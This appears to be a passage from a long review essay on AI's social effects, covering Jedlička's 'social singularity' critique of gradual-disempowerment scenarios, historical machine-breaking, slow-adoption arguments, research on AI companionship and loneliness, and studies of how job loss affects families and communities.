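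Political systems also differ, and Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of workers' rights and social security that may cushion the loss of jobs. China's Communist Party could use its control over the economy to restrict how companies deploy AI. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. They would answer that any country that holds back will fall behind its competitors. A party that controls AI tightly may also be preserving its own influence rather than its citizens'.

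The last mechanisms concern family life. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children at home grew attached within days to robots that offered warmth and touch but could not speak, and used them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. People who form such bonds may later defend AI systems in politics. But people may also turn against these systems out of what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A teenager whose AI carer decides her bedtime and monitors her reading might come to hate it, and might later vote against such systems.

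Jedlička doesn't say which response would be more common. He also concedes that nobody yet has conclusive evidence that AI systems replace human relationships in the long term, so both possibilities are extrapolations.

### The social singularity

Writers on AI often use "singularity" to mean both a technical threshold, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and the social upheaval that follows. Jedlička separates the two. He uses "social singularity" for what happens when people expect the technical threshold and respond so strongly that they redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. This can happen before the threshold is reached, or even if it never is.

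A social singularity would occur if several governments became convinced that self-improving AI was two years away and jointly shut the largest data centres, even if the engineers' estimate was wrong. The prediction would then be self-defeating, the opposite of the self-fulfilling prediction in a bank run. Ordinary protests and slow legislation don't qualify as a social singularity. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the technical threshold might arrive anyway.

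He thinks AI is especially likely to provoke such a response because people already say it will save the world or end it, which probably few people said about the threshing machine.

The idea is hard to test because Jedlička gives no probability and no measure of how large a response would have to be. He also says its timing is difficult to predict, since revolutions often surprise even their participants. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out without apparent warning. A decade without unrest would therefore be consistent with both his forecast and Kulveit and colleagues'.

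He also concedes to the pessimists that governments might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, perhaps permanently. Societies have often escaped from technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, because AI systems cleverer than people could disrupt the processes that saved them. He suggests that such systems might foresee unrest or cause it.

Jedlička says he aims to widen the range of plausible futures rather than predict one. He does widen it, but the range still includes the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and he gives no way to estimate how likely that future is.

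### What the machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička's best-known precedents are the Luddites and the Swing Riots. He describes the Luddites as English textile workers who protested against power looms in 1811 and 1812. In *The machine breakers*, however, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) argues that the Luddites of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire smashed both old and new machines to make their employers give way on wages and other matters, rather than to resist new machinery. Hobsbawm calls this tactic "collective bargaining by riot", and thinks it worked at least as well as anything else available to such workers before national trade unions.

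The Swing Riots, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines, fit Jedlička's argument better. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties between 1830 and 1832. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth used old newspapers and farm surveys to identify which parishes had the machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with threshing machines and 13.6 per cent in those without.

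That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot might have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore made a second comparison based on soil type, which the threat of riots could not change. Soil helped determine whether farmers grew wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. Each extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots in the simple comparison and more than six in the one based on soil. Both estimates link machines to more riots, but they differ so much that the size of the effect remains in doubt.

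There were fewer riots near manufacturing centres, where labourers could look for other work. Machines provoked more rioting where landowners had made labourers poorer by enclosing the common land. These patterns are some of the best evidence for Jedlička's view, particularly if AI systems also take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

The army put down the riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the labourers soon lost the wage increases they had won. But Hobsbawm says that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", and Caprettini and Voth note that the riots led to a period of institutional reform. Wiltshire cloth workers had earlier delayed the spread of machines in their trade. Resistance could therefore redirect mechanisation in particular places, although Hobsbawm is clear that it could not stop industrial capitalism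 as a whole.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt forecasts of rapid displacement for a separate reason, which doesn't depend on public unrest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They call it "normal" in the way electricity and the internet were, though both transformed society.

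Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell uses law as an example. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens only when law firms widely adopt the tool. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that this process takes time because companies have to build usable products, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the effects to take decades rather than months or years. He adds that people have a lot of collective agency over how AI changes their professions and their democracy.

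Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that any technical threshold matters as much as people think. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a company's announcement of artificial general intelligence would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. This may be sound advice, but Jedlička's bank run gives a reason to doubt it as a forecast. The depositors did not need a real insolvency to start a run, and the public may likewise react to such an announcement even if the system is not generally intelligent.

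In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 reply to new readers, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with a single model, GPT-5, had won people over to their view. They have been similarly wary of impressive results. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code or the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

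In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan qualified the argument further, saying that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI systems that build better AI systems. Even then, he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. He also comes close to Jedlička when he warns that the political backlash will be stronger than it is now if AI researchers simply accept that machines will do much of their work.

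In *at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They describe its findings as "early evidence from two case studies", so it offers limited reassurance about the discontinuity that Narayanan mentions. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the rival view that AI systems will soon automate most AI research, and that the resulting superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. If that is right, the usual delays might shrink, because the same systems could design the products and reorganise the firms.

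Kulveit and colleagues could still be right even if adoption takes decades, because their argument does not require a sudden change. Slow adoption would give people time to organise, but it would also make each step easier to accept.

### The pessimists' reply

Pessimists can accept nearly all of this history and point out that the machine-breakers lost even though much of the public supported them. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite. In 1830 some farmers put their threshing machines out for the crowd to destroy, and many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. The owners of the new machines won because the central government backed them. It deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808.

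A government with the automated forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not need those troops. They assume that such a government could hold off a revolt, and Jedlička objects that they barely develop this assumption. He doesn't disprove it, and he can't do so from his precedents, because every state that faced machine-breakers still needed people to suppress them.

The success of resistance also depends on how much people want the machines. Hobsbawm admits that he cannot tell how far threshing machines disappeared because of the riots and how far because farmers had never been keen on them. In the imagined town, the clinic has abolished six-week waits, so few residents would join a riot against it.

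Jedlička could reply that people will resist before the state has automated its police. Hobsbawm's account gives some reason to doubt this. Employers tended to introduce machines when work was plentiful and opposition was weak. By the time work became scarce again, new workers were running the machines, and the old workers could only attack the machines from outside. AI could follow the same pattern if wages rise before they collapse, as they do in the model Kulveit and colleagues use. This time, though, many people already fear AI systems that have not yet harmed them. Jedlička's argument depends on that fear leading to organised action while governments still need those people's cooperation.

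## Whether AI use replaces contact with other people

In the imagined town, most people's close friends are chatbots. Jedlička concedes that nobody has conclusively shown that AI replaces human relationships in the long term, but researchers know more about the short term. In the best experiment so far, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw slightly more of other people and became slightly less lonely. Most of them had been using AI for tasks rather than company.

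### How many people use AI for company

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found in a May 2026 survey that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes in the previous six months. The report describes these people as having "significant emotional or social" dealings with AI, but the survey's test was much looser than that. One of the seven purposes was amusement, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a limerick would count.

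The table breaks the group down. The last column multiplies each share by 0.27 to give a rough figure for all internet-using adults.

| What people in the group reported | Share of the group | Rough share of internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertaining themselves | 66% | 18% |
| Asking for advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing their feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Calling their AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
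| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Turning to AI when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplaying situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Lee Rainie, the centre's director, readily accepted the lower figure of about 8 per cent for friendship when a columnist asked him about it for the Hindustan Times article *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?*.

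Pew Research Center asked American adults about companionship more directly in February 2026. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that only 4 per cent said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice. Those figures are close to the Elon shares for loneliness and for discussing feelings, so the two surveys roughly agree on similar questions. The share using chatbots for companionship falls from 7 per cent of adults under 30 to 1 per cent of those over 65, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

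Even the people in the Elon group mostly prefer human company. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 per cent chose friends and family, 11 per cent chose AI, and 27 per cent valued both about equally. But 39 per cent had told AI things they would not tell other people. This resembles the couple who confide only in chatbots, and it is just as hard to interpret. By their own account, these users would not have told anyone else, so the chatbot displaced no one. But people sometimes tell a friend a secret because they can't bear to keep it any longer, and telling a chatbot may relieve that pressure before they reach that point.

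The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted the largest recent survey of young people, questioning 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the typical country, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion or friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes these people as having an AI companion, which suggests ongoing use, but the figure would also include someone who tried it once. *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (Infobae, 2026) notes that Gallup did not choose participants at random in 14 of the 16 countries, so people who spend a lot of time online may be over-represented.

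In the typical country, 93 per cent of these young people also have at least one close friend whom they see in person, so few of them can be living like the townspeople. An earlier survey of American teenagers, which Common Sense Media ran in April and May 2025, came closer to asking about substitution. The Post Millennial's *One third of American teens use AI chatbots for social interaction* reports that 9 per cent had used AI as a friend or best friend, and that 33 per cent had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person. But a teenager's preference for the chatbot in one conversation is weak evidence of how many conversations she has with her friends over a year.

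Estimates of romantic chatbot use vary widely. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly talk to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 7 per cent of adults under 30 ever use chatbots for companionship of any kind, unless many people who use romantic chatbots don't consider it companionship. The difference probably comes from the samples and the questions. The Wheatley researchers acknowledge that the true rate is hard to determine.

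Many more people expect AI to damage relationships than report any damage to their own. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a separate Elon poll in which 69 per cent of American adults said AI will weaken the bonds between people. But when the polling firm Verasight asked 504 adults how chatbots had affected their own sense of social connection, 47 per cent reported no change, 16 per cent said it was worse and 10 per cent said it was better (*For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection*, 2026). The rest had never used one. People may be too pessimistic about AI's effect on others, or they may be bad at noticing gradual changes in their own lives. An experiment can help to decide between these explanations because it doesn't rely on people's own judgments of how AI has affected them.

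### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3 per cent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

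The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI for fourteen days and the other 319, the control group, to go without it for one day. They included the control group's one day so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same sort of study and fewer people would drop out on learning their assignment. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, which caught people who switched to their phones.

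Participants rated their loneliness before the experiment and four times during it. They also completed short daily surveys on how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

Zhao and colleagues considered two opposite effects AI might have on contact between people. It might save people time, which they could then spend with friends, or it might take over small tasks for which people used to need each other, such as asking a colleague how to word a difficult email. Taking AI away should reduce contact if the first effect is larger and increase it if the second is.

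People who went without AI for two weeks reported more in-person interaction than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more supported by the people around them, by 0.10. In the daily surveys they also reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They did not report working significantly longer hours without AI, so these results don't support the idea that AI frees up time for friends.

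Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. To see how small this is, suppose that loneliness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of people who score below $x$. Someone exactly in the middle who becomes 0.10 standard deviations less lonely moves to

$$\Phi(-0.10) \approx 0.46.$$

If a hundred participants were ranked from least to most lonely, one in the middle would move from about fiftieth place to forty-sixth, and would probably not notice the difference. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or general well-being.

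The participants' descriptions suggest how this happened. In about 8 per cent of the answers about their social lives, people in the two-week group mentioned turning to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Another 9 per cent credited the free time or fewer distractions that came from spending less time on their devices. This second explanation has little to do with AI itself, since giving up a phone game might have had the same effect. The most common answer, from 42 per cent, was that little or nothing had changed.

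### How far to trust the result

The experiment's main strength is that it randomly assigned people to give up AI, so any difference in sociability between the two-week group and the control group at the start was due to chance. Its weaknesses come mostly from what happened after assignment.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or one day. Someone asked about loneliness after ten days without ChatGPT may guess what the researchers are looking for. The extra contact was also self-reported, with no independent count of conversations. The one-day control reduces this problem but can't remove it.

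By the end, 86 per cent of the two-week group were still answering, compared with 74 per cent of the control group. The two-week group stood to receive an $80 bonus, and the control group $5.71. If people with busy social lives were more likely to drop out of the control group, it would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their results to allow for the dropouts and got similar estimates, though reweighting works only if the people who left resemble those who stayed in the ways that matter.

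The statistical evidence is also somewhat fragile. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but found one of 0.1. If AI had no effect, the chance of a difference at least that large would be 2.8 per cent, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. But loneliness was one of three main outcomes, and the other two did not change. Correcting for three outcomes would raise the figure to 8.4 per cent, above the threshold, although the researchers registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis in advance, which is a fair argument against the correction. The abstract's claim that people spent significantly more time socialising is slightly overstated, because the average difference could easily have been due to chance and only its growth over the fortnight was significant.

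Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the extra contact explains the drop in loneliness. People who were socialising more after the first week tended to be less lonely at the end, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers rightly describe the analysis as exploratory, because they randomised who gave up AI, not how much people socialised. People who already felt better might have gone out more for that reason.

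Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. This is a bit odd, because if AI use causes loneliness, the benefit should shrink once people go back to it. Perhaps they had revived friendships that then lasted. They also said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The effect was stronger in people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longest, and unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, but early adopters may also just be different from other users.

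Still, this is good evidence that AI was a weak substitute for human contact among these users. The result doesn't extend easily to people who depend on a chatbot for company, who may not have been willing to give it up for $40 a week. The participants also gave up AI for only two weeks, and people who enjoy talking to others more during a short break may enjoy it less after several months.

### People who use AI as a companion

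Most research on chatbots and loneliness has studied people who use chatbots for company, and most of it has trouble determining whether chatbots make people lonelier. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so users may be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70 per cent higher odds of severe loneliness after Gallup allowed for other differences, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. If a quarter of the non-users were very lonely, their odds would be one to three. Raising those odds by 70 per cent gives 1.7 to three, which means about 36 per cent of the companion users would be very lonely. That is still a large gap, far larger than the effect in the Stanford experiment, but selection could account for all of it, and Gallup's researchers make clear that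 they can't tell whether it does.

A study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, where people design and talk to chatbots, provided better information about what people did. Yutong Zhang, Zhao and others, a team that overlaps heavily with that of the deactivation experiment, published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, and PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) gives some of the details. Fewer than 12 per cent of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80 per cent of the transcripts examined involved emotional and social support. Asking people their main reason for using a chatbot may therefore miss much of what they use it for.

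Heavy use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. People who told the chatbots sensitive things also tended to be worse off. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI" in many cases, but a correlation can't establish that AI made them lonelier. Someone with no friends and a recent bereavement might well use Character.AI heavily and feel terrible. Zhao and colleagues themselves list this study among those that cannot separate the effects of AI from pre-existing differences.

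Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) examined whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. Following the same people over time can show which change came first, which a single survey can't do. But it can't rule out a third cause. For example, someone might turn to a chatbot after a divorce and later become lonelier because of the divorce. Zhao and colleagues also classify this study as observational.

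In the Wheatley survey, regular users of an AI romantic companion were 46 per cent less likely to be in a stable relationship. The report's lead author, Brian Willoughby, leaves open whether the chatbots weaken relationships or unhappy partners seek out the chatbots. More than half of these users had not been fully open with their partners about their use. This secrecy could hurt a relationship even if the chatbot replaced no contact between the partners, and it could also be a sign that the relationship was already in trouble.

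Experiments are better at ruling out selection, but they answer narrower questions. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, an AI companion eased loneliness for a short time. The researchers decided who talked to it, so selection is an unlikely explanation. This result and the Stanford one could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If loneliness is partly what makes people call their friends, a companion that eases it every evening might lead them to see their friends less, just as a biscuit before dinner relieves hunger but makes people eat less dinner. PhillyVoice reports that the Character.AI researchers use a similar comparison, calling chatbot conversations "social snacks". Nobody has shown this effect, and doing so would take an experiment that measured both loneliness and contact with friends.

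A four-week randomised trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) can also separate cause from selection for anything the researchers assigned to participants. Zhao and colleagues object that trials of this kind introduce people to AI and so measure its effects on new users, which is why their own study took AI away from established users instead. Four weeks is not long enough to form the habits of someone who has consulted a chatbot daily for three years.

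Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted the AI itself using steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal calculations. This let them compare different doses of steering. Because the researchers set the dose, users' own preferences don't explain the differences between doses. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that flattering AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. This causal claim is only as strong as the researchers' control over who got the flattery. Zhao and colleagues report that both teams, like their own, found little evidence of change in people's general well-being.

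Turkle predicts that people who get used to undemanding machines will lose patience with one another, and Ibrahim and colleagues' study is one of the few attempts to measure something like this. Such a loss of patience would be a second way for AI to replace contact. People in the Stanford experiment seem to have missed out on company because they no longer needed to ask for help, whereas people who had come to like company less would avoid it even if they had more free time.

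AI companions might also have opposite effects on different people. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a research review for Google, cites studies in which companions improved the well-being of people who already had moderate social networks. It also cites evidence that rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI makes people more confident in the real one, in which case AI complements human contact. Other studies in the review link sustained use to withdrawal and loneliness. Together with the Character.AI results, these findings suggest that chatbots are most helpful to people who already have social ties and so need them least. Selection could also produce that pattern, because people with friends tend to be happier whatever software they use.

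### Children

Adults who form relationships with chatbots have usually already learned how to get on with people, while a small child is still learning, mostly from a parent. Attachment researchers call the parent a "secure base", the person a child explores from and runs back to when frightened. If a robot took over that role, it would replace human contact in a much more serious way than a chatbot that drafts emails.

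The closest test of this is the experiment by Nozawa and colleagues that Jedlička cites, in which children grew attached to robots. Selection is unlikely to explain the attachment, because children like these don't seek robots out because they are lonely. The robots could not speak, so the attachment did not depend on conversation.

The children turned to the robots for security while their mothers were absent. Children also cling to blankets and teddy bears when a parent leaves, and few people think these replace the parent. A stronger test would be to put the mother and the robot in the same room and observe which one the child runs to after a fall. If the child still ran to the mother after a year with the robot, the robot would only be a comfort in her absence.

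Even then, the robot could reduce contact by changing what the parents do. A father who sees that his daughter is happy with it may stay at work another hour each day, even if she never preferred the robot to him. An experiment that observes only the child would miss this, so researchers would also have to record how much time the parents spend with her before and after the robot arrives.

The Gallup survey gives some reason to think that physical presence matters for older children. Severe loneliness fell from 32 to 21 per cent as the quality of young people's in-person friendships rose, but it stayed at about a third however highly they rated friends they knew only online. Those online friends were human, so the absence of a person can't explain the difference. The survey also found that 10 per cent of young people without a trusted adult outside the family had no close friends, online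 or in person, compared with 2 per cent of those who had such an adult. The town with AI tutors would have removed one of the people most likely to be that adult. These findings are correlations, however, and Gallup warns that the group without close friends is small.

### Favours between strangers

Much human contact happens between people who are not friends. On Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, anyone can post a question about code that won't work, and strangers answer it without pay. The answers stay up for others who have the same problem later. The number of new questions has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, probably because a chatbot replies in seconds and doesn't mark questions as duplicates.

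This is an unusually clear case of substitution, because programmers are asking much the same questions but putting them to a chatbot instead of other people. Chatbots are the most obvious cause of the fall, but other things may have contributed. After many years, a site of this kind has already answered most of the common questions, and some users disliked how its regulars treated beginners.

It is less clear how much contact anyone has lost. Most exchanges on the site were brief and impersonal, and few programmers would say they had lost a friend. But a system of mutual help of the kind Putnam describes has shrunk. A chatbot's answer also helps only the person who asked, whereas a published one could help thousands. Denton and colleagues cite researchers who speculate that people who get answers on demand will learn less and add less to shared knowledge. The chatbots learned partly from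 such sites, so their answers might eventually get worse too.

The recipe requests in the Stanford experiment are a household example of the same thing. Suppose a new mother asks a chatbot about her baby's rash at midnight instead of asking the woman next door in the morning. She gets her answer sooner without disturbing anyone, but the neighbour loses a chance to help, and neither learns that the other was awake at midnight. One person in the Elon survey, explaining why AI isn't a friend, wrote that "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships". Surveys of chatbot users would miss the neighbour if she has never used one, even though fewer people now ask her for help.

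For the same reason, an experiment on individuals could give a wrong estimate of the effect's size. When the Stanford participants gave up AI, the people around them were still willing to share recipes. If a whole town had spent ten years asking chatbots instead of each other, one resident who stopped might find that nobody else was in the habit of helping.

### What would show lasting substitution

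A study would have to run for years to show that AI replaces friends, partners or parents, since people mostly lose friends by slowly failing to ring them. It would also have to be large. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations. For an effect as small as the one in the Stanford experiment, $d = 0.1$, and each group needs about 1,600 people who are still answering at the end.

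Nobody is going to ban 1,600 people from using AI for five years. Researchers could instead offer something at random, such as a free subscription to an AI companion, and follow both those who got the offer and those who didn't. Suppose that 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second end up using a companion regularly, and that the first group has on average 0.06 fewer close friends. The offer changed the behaviour of 30 per cent of people, so if it affected friendships only through the companion, the loss for each of them is

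$$\frac{0.06}{0.40 - 0.10} = 0.2 \text{ friends}.$$

A law could also make this kind of comparison possible. If a country barred under-18s from companion apps, researchers could compare people who turned 18 just before the apps became popular with people who turned 18 shortly afterwards. The two groups would be very similar except in how early they got access.

The study would need to ask participants to name the people they turn to for particular things, such as a lift to hospital or advice about a marriage, and see whether they start turning to AI instead. Counting friends would not be enough, because people can lose friends for many reasons. The study should also question some of the people named, since a man may report that he is as close to his sister as ever when she hasn't heard from him since the spring. For couples, the researchers would have to record what partners tell each other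 as well as how many hours they spend together.

To measure the effect on neighbours and helpers, researchers would have to assign whole schools or villages instead of individuals. That requires many more people, because residents of the same village influence one another, so forty villages give far less information than forty thousand independent volunteers.

Replacement is easiest to study with friends, since a few years might be enough to detect it. With partners, the question is partly whether AI use keeps people from marrying who otherwise would have, and the answer may not be clear until the participants are in their forties. Replacement is even harder to study with parents, because a researcher can't ethically assign a robot to raise a child. The evidence would have to come from families who chose one themselves, and those families would differ from others in ways that make it hard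 to isolate the robot's effect.

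## What happens to families and communities when paid work disappears

AI could also change families that never use a chatbot, by taking the jobs they live on. A warehouse worker who loses his job loses his wages, and he may also lose his reason to get up in the morning, the company of his coworkers, and some of his in-laws' respect. The evidence on job loss is older and better than the evidence on AI companions, because employers have long been closing factories for other reasons.

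### What a job supplies besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called earning a living the manifest function of employment, because it is the reason people give for having a job. She thought employment also had five latent functions, which few people take a job to get. A job structures the day and the week, brings people into regular contact with others outside the family, makes them feel useful to a shared effort, and gives them a status. It also keeps them active; Jahoda assumed that people tend towards idleness when nobody sets them goals.

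Jahoda considered these to be deep-seated needs, as Paul, Scholl and colleagues explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023). She thought hobbies or voluntary work could partly meet them, but that only employment did so fully and regularly enough. If she was right, a government could replace every lost wage and people would still be worse off, and their clubs and marriages might suffer too. Danaher thinks work is bad for most people and expects them to do better with games, family and friends.

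### The village that lost its factory

Jahoda's theory grew out of research in Marienthal, a small textile village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna. The factory closed in 1929, and nearly every family lost work. When researchers arrived more than two years later, only one family in five had anyone earning a regular wage. Three-quarters lived on unemployment payments, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

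In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel combined statistics with close observation. Their team of ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village. They went through library and club records and asked residents to write down what they did each hour. They also ran a medical service, which helped people and produced data on their health. Lotte Danzinger, who did about a third of the fieldwork, wrote up her interviews from memory because people would have stopped talking if she had taken notes.

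The unemployed had unlimited time but read less. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, despite a reduced price for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27 per cent of its subscriptions, though it cost the unemployed more.

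Clubs shrank as well. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the athletics club about half. The glee club lost 62 per cent, though mainly because the factory's office staff had moved away. Fees can't explain these losses, since the clubs had cut them almost to nothing for the unemployed. Most of the organisations that didn't shrink saved their members money. The cycling club, which helped with compulsory insurance, kept its numbers, and a cremation society that spared families a sudden funeral bill grew by 19 per cent. Oscar Oeser overstated the decline in a 1939 summary of the study when he wrote that political and debating clubs "disappeared".

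The men also lost track of time. Eighty-eight men out of a hundred wore no watch. A 33-year-old man, accounting for part of his morning, wrote only "In the meantime midday comes around." From a window, the researchers watched a hundred people walk along the main street. Forty-six of the 68 men stopped at least twice, compared with five of the 32 women.

Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run, so Jahoda and colleagues call them unpaid rather than unemployed. They had less to do than when they also worked eight hours at the factory, yet many wanted to go back. One said it was "not only for the money" but also because she felt shut in alone at home.

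Marienthal is a single village, and the researchers had no similar village with a working factory to compare it with. Its people were also very poor. One boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes, and poverty alone might well have left his father with no wish to read. The researchers sorted about a hundred families by attitude, from unbroken to apathetic, and those who coped worst had the least money. So lost income probably explains much of the apathy, even though borrowing a book cost nothing.

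The unemployed in Marienthal mostly lost interest in politics, although political activists at the time had expected unemployed people to rebel. One official of the young socialists gave up politics entirely when he lost his job. This counts against Jedlička's suggestion that displaced workers will organise, but he is thinking of skilled professionals, who may have more money to fall back on.

The villagers could still enjoy each other's company. One December evening, men at the Workmen's Club told tall stories for hours. Jahoda believed, however, that only work of some kind could counter the villagers' resignation. When she returned in late 1933, she argued for using a compulsory work scheme, even though she strongly opposed the government that ran it.

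### Marriage and children after job losses

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, had hundreds of places to compare. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and examined how competition from Chinese imports affected adults aged 18 to 39 between 1990 and 2014. They measured the exposure of area $i$ as

$$\Delta IP_i = \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_i}\,\Delta IP_j,$$

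where $L_{ij}/L_i$ is the share of the area's workers who were in industry $j$ in 1990, and $\Delta IP_j$ is the growth in Chinese imports that compete with that industry, relative to the size of its American market. An area that made the things China began to export therefore has a high score.

Imports might also have risen in some industries because American factories were failing anyway. To isolate the part of the increase that came from changes in China, Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. They also split each area's exposure by whether men or women held the threatened jobs.

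The table gives the effect of a one-unit rise in exposure, roughly what the average area experienced in a decade. The second and third columns show what the effect would be if the whole rise affected only men's jobs or only women's jobs.

| Change over a decade | Actual mix of jobs | Men's jobs only | Women's jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are married (percentage points) | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
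| Births per 1,000 women | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried (percentage points) | +0.5 | +3.3 | −2.6 |
| Children in poor households (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.1 | −1.1 |

The rise in unmarried mothers under the actual mix of jobs and the fall in child poverty when women's jobs were hit could easily be due to chance. The other figures are fairly secure. The last two columns show effects in opposite directions, which would not happen if joblessness simply damaged families.

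Autor and colleagues interpret this using the economist Gary Becker's theory that couples gain from marriage partly because the higher earner can concentrate on paid work and the other on the home. That gain shrinks when men's wages fall relative to women's and grows when women's wages fall relative to men's. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued more simply that men without secure jobs make poor husbands whatever women earn. Trade reduced men's earnings both absolutely and relative to women's, so Autor and colleagues can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

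Among people aged 18 to 25 in exposed areas, women who were not working mostly went into education, while more men ended up neither working nor studying. Young men's deaths also rose relative to women's, by 64 per 100,000 over a decade, with drug and alcohol poisoning and HIV accounting for much of the increase. Women in these areas may therefore have better reasons to stay single than men's relative wages.

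Job losses from trade explain only part of the decline in marriage in the United States. Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition caused 2.4 points of the 16.7-percentage-point fall in the share of young women who were married. By their estimates, Chinese competition accounts for a larger share of the fall in young men's employment, 3.9 of 7.2 points.

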